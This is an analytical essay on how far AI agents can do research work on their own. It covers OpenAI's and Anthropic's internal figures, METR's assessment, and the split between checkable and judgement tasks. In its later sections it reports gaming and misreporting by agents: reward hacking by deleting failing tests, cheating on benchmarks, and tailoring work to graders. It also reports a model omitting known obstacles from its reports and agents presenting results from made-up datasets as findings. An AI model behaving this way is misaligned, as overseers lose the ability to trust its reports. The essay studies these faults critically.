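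OpenAI changed its method before November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the comparison between March and October uses the updated method, so the change doesn't explain the rise. However, the newer figures shouldn't be read as a continuation of the September graph.

Finishing without intervention is a demanding standard, since a single correction disqualifies a task. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. The success rate for tasks of that length, with help allowed, must therefore have been more than twice the unaided rate. If the two studies count the same way, March's unaided rate of 13% corresponds to roughly 26% or more with help.

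In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Extending METR's type of success curve through the two bands in October's figures suggests that such a system would have about a 17% chance of completing a task of three eight-hour days without help. It would sometimes succeed, but not reliably enough for anyone to plan a project around it.

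### Watching a training run and writing serving code

Success rates differ widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. The table gives OpenAI's estimates of unaided success for August to October. The figures for the three broad categories come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and those for technical questions and environments come from the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

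| Kind of work | Level of detail | Success without help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | Specific task | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | Specific task | 72% |
| Communication | Broad category | 69% |
| Analysis | Broad category | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | Broad category | 43% |
| Launching training runs | Specific task | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | Specific task | 29% |
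| Writing code to run and serve models | Specific task | 25% |

Agents do best when they produce information for a person and worst when they produce software that other systems will rely on. This is surprising at first, because these agents were built to write code, and code is the easiest output for a computer to check. One explanation is that a report on a training run can be useful even if it is slightly incomplete, while serving code has to work with everything around it. Another is that answering a question may usually be a shorter job than building an environment, in which case task length, rather than the kind of work, would explain part of the gap.

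Even the best of these rates is well below what the reliability test requires. If its failures are independent, an agent that succeeds at 79% of monitoring jobs will succeed at ten in a row about 9% of the time. A team relying on it to watch an expensive run overnight would want a second safeguard.

The spread also helps with a question OpenAI raises about its own figures, which is how much of the rise came from better agents and how much from researchers getting better at choosing tasks for them. If people gave agents more monitoring and less serving code, the average would rise even with the same model. But every kind of work in the table has a rate of at least 25%, so no mixture of them at October's rates could produce March's average of 23% for two-to-four-hour tasks. A change in the mixture could explain the whole rise only if agents do much worse on two-to-four-hour tasks than on other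 tasks of the same kind. Researchers may also have learned which serving tasks to avoid and how to phrase requests, which the table wouldn't show. Better models still seem likely to account for a good part of the improvement.

A direct test would be to give October's agents a sample of March's requests, with the code restored to how it was then. The tasks would be the same, so any gain would have to come from the model or the harness. OpenAI is well placed to run this test because it has the records.

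### When delegation is worth it

Researchers use agents heavily, even though the agents' unaided success rate is only 46%. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays (about 46 hours) per researcher per calendar day, equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock. This was eleven times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). More than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once at their busiest moment of the day, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

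Delegating a task can save time even if the agent fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a task would take the researcher three hours, the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and a failed attempt is worthless. Delegating it saves her an average of 0.46 × 180, or about 83 minutes, before subtracting the time she spends writing the request and checking the result. She gains about an hour per task if those take 20 minutes, but loses time if they take two hours. At March's success rate of 23%, she would have saved time only if they took less than about 41 minutes.

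The benefit therefore depends heavily on how easily she can recognise a failure. TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI often need close supervision, because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Someone running 16 agents has half an hour for each in an eight-hour day. That is plenty of time to read a summary of a training run, but it may not be enough to find a subtle fault in several thousand lines of new code.

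In a survey of 101 staff, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who used a model from 2024. These answers are hypothetical, and they are more evidence of usefulness than of independence, because an agent that fails half its tasks can still be very valuable to someone who can quickly discard the failures.

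Spending is an even less direct measure. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. These figures are based on OpenAI's list prices for outside customers, and the company itself presumably pays less. EconoTimes notes that the increase may reflect a move to more expensive models or changes in the harness as well as more activity. The total would also include any work on tasks the agents failed to finish.

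### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

Naam bases his case against the benchmarks on the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in real work. He estimates this at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google estimate comes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. That chart covers a single period, so it shows no trend.

Naam compares these real-work lengths with estimates based on benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubles with each gain of about five points. Naam uses this rule to estimate horizons for newer models. His estimate for OpenAI is 33 times the real-work length, which works out to about nine hours, and his estimate for Google is 41 times the length, or about six hours.

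Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation, because METR had not measured those horizons directly. But METR did measure Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, which is roughly 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The extrapolation therefore doesn't explain most of the gap.

The best candidate explanation is that METR times people who are new to the code, and they may take up to ten times as long as an expert. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the system, the two sets of task lengths aren't directly comparable. The next table converts them to the same basis, then turns each remaining gap into a delay, assuming one doubling every four months.

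| How much longer a newcomer takes | Gap at OpenAI | Gap at Google | Delay behind the benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No longer | 33 times | 41 times | 20 to 21 months |
| 3 times as long | 11 times | 14 times | 14 to 15 months |
| 10 times as long | 3.3 times | 4.1 times | 7 to 8 months |

Agents' performance on real work lags by less than a year with the largest correction, and by closer to two years with none. The shorter delay would give someone who expects agents to be running large projects by 2028 little reason to change that forecast.

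Which row is right depends on whose time OpenAI estimated. Its September post describes the bands only as the estimated time "a human would take". If the estimate assumes an experienced researcher on the team, the last row may be close to the truth. If it assumes a generic skilled programmer, as METR's times do, the estimates need no conversion and the gap is as large as Naam claims.

Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as models improve, which would make progress in real work look slower than it is. Tasks in the same band take a person roughly the same time, but they can differ in difficulty. A three-hour job in October may have involved a vaguer request or less familiar code than one in March. OpenAI did report in September that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks. But people also learn what agents are bad at and stop asking for it, which could raise the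 success rate. These changes in what people delegate are a reason to distrust the trend, but they don't show that the true trend is steeper.

Real requests can also be ambiguous or impossible. A researcher may forget to say which of two models she means, or ask for a plot of data that no longer exists. METR removes such tasks from its suite when it finds them, but in a log of ordinary work they would count against the agent. Naam's 16-minute figure already includes an upward adjustment for such requests and for errors in the agents' tools, so adjusting it again would count these problems twice.

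### Is the gap growing?

Naam bases his claim that the gap widened between June and October on the slow growth of the 80% length at OpenAI.

A rough version of the calculation applies METR's curve to OpenAI's two published bands. It treats every task in a band as if it were of middling length, about 2 hours 50 minutes in one band and 5 hours 40 minutes in the other.

1. In March, the rates were 23% and 13%. The curve through them reaches 50% at about 51 minutes and 80% at about 13 minutes.
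2. In October, the rates were 46% and 35%. The curve now reaches 50% at about 2 hours 13 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes.
3. Over the seven months, the 50% length grew 2.6-fold, which is one doubling every five months. The 80% length grew only 1.3-fold, which is one doubling every 19 months.

At the 50% success level, agents improved a little more slowly on real work than on the benchmarks, where the doubling time is about 3.6 to 4 months. The gap widened by a factor of perhaps 1.3 to 1.5 in seven months, which errors in the data could easily produce. At the 80% level, however, agents hardly improved on real work.

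The 80% values are much less certain, though, because they lie about three doublings below the middle of the shorter band. If October's rate for the longer band had been 30% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% length would be 36 minutes instead of 16. Oddly, a worse result on long tasks would more than double the estimate. METR's curves have the same weakness far from the 50% point.

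Requests that no agent could complete affect the 80% trend as well as its level. The next table repeats the calculation without them, assuming they make up a fixed share of all requests.

| Share of requests that no agent could complete | 80% length in March | 80% length in October | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
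| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

Impossible requests make progress look slower because they limit the success rate an agent can reach. If that limit were 80%, an agent could never reach the 80% standard overall, however good it became. Naam says that uncertainty about these requests doesn't change any of his overall conclusions much. On this cruder calculation, however, dependable performance in real work could be nearly stagnant or improving about two-thirds as fast as the benchmarks, depending on what is assumed about impossible requests.

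Naam is right that a nine-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean someone at OpenAI can assign a nine-hour job and expect the agent to finish it. His evidence that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening is weaker, because it comes from the part of the curve that the data constrain least. The cause of the failures matters little to a manager deciding what to delegate this month, since she still loses an afternoon to an impossible request if the agent doesn't notice the problem and ask.

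### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic instead uses an index to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

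This share can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46% because the two percentages have different denominators. OpenAI counts only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic counts all its AI research and development. If OpenAI's staff gave agents half of their work and the agents finished 46% of that half alone, that would be 23% of the total. Anthropic's standard also allows for supervision, while OpenAI's doesn't allow a single intervention.

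In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude did nearly all the work, but the engineer made the most consequential decision. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the agent did the executing and left part of the delivering to the engineer.

The index weights tasks by human working time, so a 20-hour task counts 40 times as much as a half-hour one. This is sensible for measuring how much work agents have taken over from people, but a few long tasks can change the total a lot. Claude also supplied some of the ratings. Anthropic found that agents tend to be over-confident when they grade their own output, so Claude might also overstate how much of a task it led.

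A straight line through the index's two published values gains about four percentage points a month and passes 50% in February 2027. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolates Anthropic's data to get Claude leading research by mid-2027 and "plausibly near full automation" by the end of that year. However, OpenAI's September post gives a reason to expect a slowdown. As agents take over some tasks, the ones they are worst at fill more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and the first quarter of the work may well have been the easiest to hand over.

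### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, an outside group, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to assess how these agents affect the company's overall progress. As described earlier, METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Employees told METR that the gain comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, not from "fully autonomous contributions". METR saw some signs that such contributions will soon play a larger role.

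Fast progress is compatible with limited autonomy. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Even if that figure were accurate, research as a whole wouldn't go 12 times faster, because some of it would still proceed at the old speed. If AI makes a share f of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process takes (1 − f) + f/12 of the original time. For overall progress to double, this must equal one half, so f is about 55%. Agents could therefore produce the doubling that METR found by speeding up a little over half of the work 12 times, with a person in charge throughout.

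The figure of 12 is unreliable, so the real share could be quite different. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company. If ten engineers each write twice as much code but one person has to approve it all, the company's output depends on how much that person can approve.

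METR's main figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The lower figure fits Naam's remark that much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can speed up without any help from agents by copying what has already worked elsewhere.

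The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released and outsiders can't test. METR adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast. It also notes that the index consists of tasks that are easy to verify. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

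Few people can check the evidence behind these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risks METR is worried about. That may be a good reason to withhold the details, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

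The finding about assistance has another weakness, which is that METR attributes it to what employees said. Researchers might underrate the agents' part in work they consider their own. But the employees described the agents as assistants even though their company was about to sell shares to the public, which would have given them a reason to make the agents sound more independent. McCandlish similarly summarises METR's view, writing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

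AI agents can evidently reach a threshold for faster research while people still direct the work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that, despite their limited autonomy, they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Cotra goes further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi. Based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she thinks the company has already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

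### What the researchers still do

OpenAI's records give some idea of which work people still do themselves. For its September post, the company sorted the text its agents produced into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every phase between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, and technical help and monitoring of runs later grew noticeably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output throughout.

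The amount of text is a poor guide to its importance, since a decision to abandon a project might take one sentence while the project's code might run to 10,000 lines. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a system.

Agents have most visibly replaced colleagues in helping with technical problems. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Fewer people also asked for help in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those requests instead. This evidence doesn't rely on an AI classifier to label whether an agent succeeded. Researchers would presumably have gone back to their colleagues if the agents' answers hadn't worked.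 The drop in requests fits the 72% success rate on technical questions fairly well.

The company also asked its staff where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea they named and said models had helped to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited the agent with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

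A few interviews can't establish a trend, and it is often hard to tell afterwards who had an idea first. A count of tasks finished without help would also exclude work where an agent suggested a decisive change during a conversation, because the researcher was involved the whole time. Success rates for delegated tasks could therefore leave out some of the agents' most valuable work, and some of the work they are furthest from doing alone.

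## Goals whose success cannot be checked automatically

A verifiable task is one where a program can check success, for instance by running tests. In a judgement task, only people can assess success, or nobody can until much later. Writing a new payment page for a shop is mostly a verifiable task, while deciding whether that page is what drives customers away is a judgement task. Much of the work that OpenAI's researchers keep for themselves, such as choosing which idea to pursue, also consists of judgement tasks.

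A general optimiser would have to make many important choices for which feedback is slow, expensive or absent. A company that opens an office abroad may need five years to learn whether it pays for itself. It can't try ten cities first, and it never finds out how the second-best city would have done. A system that improves its plans only by trying them and observing the results would have little feedback to learn from here. A general optimiser would have to predict which choice leads to the better outcome.

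### Why training favours tasks with a check

Developers have made models much better at code and mathematics through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a scorer gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the steps in the better attempts more probable. A common version, GRPO, compares each attempt with others at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

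Suppose a model tries to repair the date parser eight times and the test passes twice. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6, so training reinforces whatever the two passing attempts did. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

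Training an agent on ten thousand tasks, with eight attempts at each, requires 80,000 rewards. A computer cluster can run that many test suites quickly, but a specialist who spent two hours scoring each attempt would need 160,000 hours, or about 80 working years.

The specialist's marks would also be noisy. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of reviews. Delay makes the problem worse. If a laboratory waited a year to reward a model for its choice of research direction, dozens of other decisions would also have affected the result.

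Developers therefore have far more training material for coding problems with verified solutions than for open-ended ones. According to *FrontierSmith* (He, Mang and colleagues, 2026), programming contest sites offer hundreds of thousands of problems with verified solutions. FrontierCS and ALE-bench, two of the largest collections of open-ended coding problems, have about 240 and 40. On FrontierCS's algorithmic problems, human experts scored 95.41 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, now an old model, scored 29.37.

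In these collections, "open-ended" means only that a problem has no known best answer; a program can still measure how good any answer is. He et al. produce more of these problems by altering ordinary contest problems. For example, a fast exact method can find the shortest set of cables that connects a group of towns. If only a few cables may meet at each town, no fast exact method is known, but a program can still add up the length of cable in any proposed network.

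Training on 200 such problems raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on FrontierCS by 8.82 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 12.12. In He and colleagues' comparison, training on the altered problems raised scores by 5.24 points more than training on ordinary contest problems. So a model can learn from problems that nobody has solved perfectly, as long as its attempts can be scored.

### Packing circles with a scoring script

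The same is true of an agent at work. In *Can Coding Agents Optimize Algorithms Autonomously?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, three mathematical problems on which specialised AI systems had set records. Each problem came with a description, a naive starting solution and a script that scored solutions.

In one of the problems, the agent has to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. A good arrangement is hard to find but easy to check, because the script only has to compare 325 pairs of circles and make sure that no circle crosses the edge of the square.

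| Problem | Aim | Claude Code | Best published result | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle packing | Highest total | 2.63598844 | 2.63598308 | 16.6 hours |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lowest value | 0.38086945 | 0.38087532 | 30.8 hours |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lowest value | 1.5028628969 | 1.5028628983 | 40.4 hours |

The improvements are tiny. The circle-packing record rose by two parts in a million, and the margin on the autocorrelation problem is about one part in a billion, which is a tie for most purposes. The more notable result is that a general coding product, with no special search program around it, kept up with systems researchers built for such problems.

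Long before that, the agent was ready to stop when its circle packing had reached 2.50, which it called "a good result" although it was about 5% below the record. Liu and colleagues told it that the record was 2.6359 and that they believed it could do better. It then tried different kinds of method. In a web search, it found a discussion of a technique that adjusts the circles' centres and radii together. Using this technique raised its result to 2.619, and many rounds of small changes produced the remaining improvement.

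On the Erdős problem, the agent declared a "final result" that was slightly better than the published one. This time the prompt contained no new facts, only a request to aim for larger improvements. Within minutes the agent found that dividing the problem more finely gave better solutions, and its margin over the published result eventually grew sevenfold.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents tend to satisfice, or settle for a solution that seems good enough. This is an odd weakness in a system meant to resemble an optimiser, but it seems easy to fix when there is a score. A script could send the Erdős prompt every time the agent stopped. The circle-packing prompt is harder to automate because it included a statement that a much higher score was possible, and it may be that nobody knows this for a new problem.

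The score also limited the damage from the agent's own poor decisions, because bad ideas scored badly and the agent could tell which solutions to keep. On the autocorrelation problem it ran one unhelpful method more than 15 times, apparently because it kept losing track of its earlier conclusions. On the Erdős problem it launched 174 background jobs and never read nearly 60% of the completion notices. These mistakes wasted hours. Two jobs also wrote to the same file, and the weaker one kept overwriting the stronger one's solutions until the agent noticed and stopped the weaker job. Liu and colleagues can't guarantee that another run would do as well.

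Choosing good ideas matters more when each one is expensive to test. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR experiment in which six models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, tried to improve an already highly optimised entry. The two best were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The competition's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

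That result may already be out of date. OpenAI tests new models on its own NanoGPT task, and Mowshowitz, in thezvi, calls GPT-6.2 Astra's score on it a huge jump. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but a weakness on a scored task can evidently disappear within months.

### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also included two tasks that no program could score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments.

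Designing an evaluation is an example of a judgement task. The designer has to choose an ability worth measuring, find tasks that are neither trivial nor impossible, and anticipate how a model might pass without having the ability. A program can confirm that the evaluation runs, but people find out whether it is useful only when they try to learn something from the results.

METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, for example if it marks a design that someone could make useful with more work.

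The models were also worse than people at rating arguments. Newsroom America gives no scores for either task, so its account doesn't show how large the gaps were.

In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a similar task, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which is a set of rated conceptual arguments. Once people have rated the arguments, a program can compare a model's ratings with theirs, which makes a judgement task almost verifiable. But the program measures agreement with the raters, so a model would lose marks if it noticed a flaw that all of them had missed.

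### Two research questions, graded by the people who had answered them

Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing a whole research project. They gave an agent the central question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, one about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for data in tables. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the people who graded its work had spent months on the same question.

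The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness. For each question it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, its own computer and access to the open web. It did all the engineering without human help. The authors then reviewed the two resulting papers as they would any conference submission and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

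The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the researchers had taken. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, and presented the failures as real findings. This is like giving a drug to six people, seeing no effect and publishing a paper that says the drug doesn't work. Even if every calculation were correct, the paper would be worthless because six patients are too few to settle the question.

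Both runs ended with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although the instructions encouraged the agents to use it, so a shortage of time or money doesn't explain this. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They also ignored explicit rules, including strict limits on the paper's length.

As instructed, the agents sent drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds, and no review recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results.

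On LongCLI-Bench, by contrast, test results more than doubled the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed over three attempts. A failed test usually points to a fault in the code that the agent can fix without changing the rest. But if a reviewer objects that a dataset is too small to support the conclusion, the agent may have to throw away three days of work. On the judgement tasks, the agents received criticism that was roughly right and didn't act on it well, so a lack of feedback can't be the whole problem.

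Some AI-written papers have passed blind peer review. Kirgis and colleagues mention a system that submitted three papers to a 2025 workshop, where one scored above the acceptance threshold. They consider this weak evidence because reviewing is inconsistent and because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

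The study's own method has problems too. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, had already argued that AI will not replace software engineers. The study covered only two research questions. A second run on one of them, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, reproduced nearly all the same failures, so the harness probably didn't cause them. Both models are older than the best ones now available.

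The study also had no human comparison, so the low scores don't show that the agents did worse than a person would have in the same time. A capable researcher new to the question might well fail to write an acceptable paper in six days. The abandoned aims and unspent money are better evidence of poor judgement, because a researcher who knew the draft was failing would probably have used the remaining time to try something else.

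### When the check becomes the goal

A check can be too narrow even if the agent makes no attempt to cheat. In an earlier study, METR ran agents from early 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The code "often passed all test cases but very rarely passed manual review" (METR, 2025). The projects could not have used it as it was, because of missing tests, untidy formatting or generally poor quality. The sample was small and the agents are long out of date. Developers can also easily check formatting automatically, but it is harder to write a program that detects code nobody will want to maintain.

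In reward hacking, the agent exploits the same gap between the check and the goal more fully. It optimises for passing the check, for example by deleting the date parser's failing test.

Hacking should be most common on hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a chance *a* of solving a task honestly in one attempt and a chance *c* of passing by a trick. Then:

share of passes that are tricks = c / (a + c)

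If *a* is 80% and *c* is 2%, about one pass in 40 is a trick. On a harder task, where *a* is also 2%, half of the passes are tricks. An outer loop that restarts the agent until the check passes doesn't change the share of tricks, but it makes a pass, honest or not, almost certain. In training, the GRPO formula gives the same advantage to a trick as to an honest solution, so on hard tasks a model can learn tricks about as quickly as it learns the skill.

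This fits how often agents tried to cheat on SWE-Marathon's very long tasks. Cheating also makes measurements less reliable. METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

Agents don't always exploit a loophole when they find one. While packing circles, Claude Code found that one method scored higher by exploiting small rounding tolerances, which made the arrangement slightly invalid. It worked out the cause and corrected it. A script that ignored overlaps of two millionths would have let each of the 26 radii grow by one millionth, adding 0.000026 to the total, about five times the margin by which the agent beat the record. Even a simple geometric check needs to be written carefully when an agent is searching hard for high scores.

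For judgement tasks, a person or another model can grade the work in place of a program, but the agent then has a reason to produce whatever the grader likes. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will regard highly, whether or not the user wanted it. He reports that "mission creep", where the model goes beyond the request, is common as a result. In his view, the model can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user meant.

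Most of the reactions he collected were negative. At Every, a company of about 30 people that tests new models on its own work, nobody who tried the model switched back to it, and the team found it stopped too soon when building complete programs. Stopping too soon and wandering off both come from misjudging how much the user wanted. People with well-defined problems were happier. One user had spent two months on a mathematics project with Claude Opus 5.5 before GPT-6.2 Astra finished it. Several others recommended using it as a subordinate agent, with another model to keep it on course.

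These are impressions from people who chose to comment, collected by a writer who already considers the model misaligned, so they can't show how common the problems are. But in at least one benchmark, which thezvi cites, GPT-6.2 Astra scored four times as high on alignment as the previous best model, largely because it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data.

OpenAI's own evaluations provide firmer evidence of a related fault. In the system card, the technical document published with the release, the company reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the new models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to a passage that thezvi quotes from the card.

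An omission of this kind does little harm when a test suite will run anyway, but on a judgement task the person may be relying mostly on the agent's report. Suppose an agent compares two suppliers for the shop and recommends the cheaper one, but doesn't mention that it couldn't open that supplier's delivery records. The owner can't tell that the comparison lacks those records unless she repeats the work. Training could plausibly cause such omissions, because a report without problems looks better to most graders, though OpenAI's finding doesn't establish the cause.

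### Will judgement catch up?

Agents' judgement may lag behind their skill at checkable tasks, such as coding, by a fixed delay of about a year. Someone who expects agents to complete month-long software projects in 2027 could then expect them to complete month-long research projects of similar quality in 2028. Judgement may instead improve more slowly than checkable skills, so that the delay keeps growing, or it may stop improving at some point.

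Suppose the length of task agents can do doubles every four months when success can be checked automatically, and that judgement tasks are 12 months behind. Agents can then do checkable tasks eight times as long as the judgement tasks they can do, and this ratio stays the same as long as the delay does. If the length for judgement tasks instead doubles only every eight months, after two years the ratio grows to 64 and the delay to 24 months.

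On METR's evaluation-design task, models went from clearly below the bar to about level with it in a year. This is some evidence that progress on hard-to-check goals is delayed, or at least that it has not stopped completely. But two verbal grades are not enough to tell whether the gap with checkable tasks shrank or grew. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, Newsroom America reports.

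Results on TasteVal, a benchmark of "experimental research taste", look more encouraging, since GPT-6.2 Astra beat the existing trend. However, thezvi notes that the benchmark may measure skill at designing experiments more than taste, that the essayist Gwern found serious problems with it, and that some answers may have leaked. Any automatic test of taste also needs an answer key, so it can only cover choices whose results are already known.

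Progress in research as a whole also doesn't show whether agents can pursue goals like these on their own. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop research from speeding up further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. But employees credited the speed-up mainly to agents that assisted researchers, who could supply the judgement themselves.

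The complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra are some evidence against the idea that judgement improves in the same way as checkable skill, after a fixed delay. If it did, each new model should have better judgement than the last. Many users instead found Astra stronger on hard problems but worse at understanding what they wanted, and OpenAI found the model's reports less complete. This release could be an exception. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models pleasant to use, and promised to prioritise this in upcoming releases.

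This evidence fits slower, less regular progress on such goals better than it fits a fixed delay or a permanent limit. Training on checkable tasks seems to improve judgement somewhat as a side effect, but it also rewards habits that make judgement worse, such as tailoring work to the grader. The net effect could vary from one model to the next.

The gap could also narrow if developers make more judgement tasks checkable, as He and colleagues did for one kind of coding problem. Somebody has to design those checks and notice when they reward the wrong thing. Agents that did this well could extend their own training into new fields, and the gap might then close quickly. METR's evaluation-design task comes close to testing this ability, so it is more informative about the future than most benchmarks agents now pass. METR's staff have not yet seen a design from an agent that they would use.

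## Work outside software

An agent on a laptop can order boxes, email a supplier or move money, because a computer can do each of these by sending commands. Applying the breadth test requires evidence of how much can be done with such commands in practice, and of how well agents perform in fields other than software.

### From a command to the world

Suppose the owner of the online shop asks an agent to find a cheaper packaging supplier, order 5,000 boxes and have them on the shelves by Friday. The agent has five ways to act, each with its own obstacles.

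| Route | What the agent might do | What can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scripts and programming interfaces | Work out from the sales records how many boxes the shop uses | It has no password or access key, or the supplier's system accepts no orders from programs |
| Browser | Fill in the supplier's order form | A login code goes to the owner's phone, or the site blocks automated visitors |
| Messages | Ask three suppliers for a quote | Nobody has to answer, and a reply may arrive after the agent has stopped |
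| Payments | Pay the deposit | The bank checks the payer's identity, or the card has a spending limit |
| People | Arrange for a courier to deliver the boxes and an employee to stack them | Someone has to agree to do the work, and the agent can't inspect the boxes itself |

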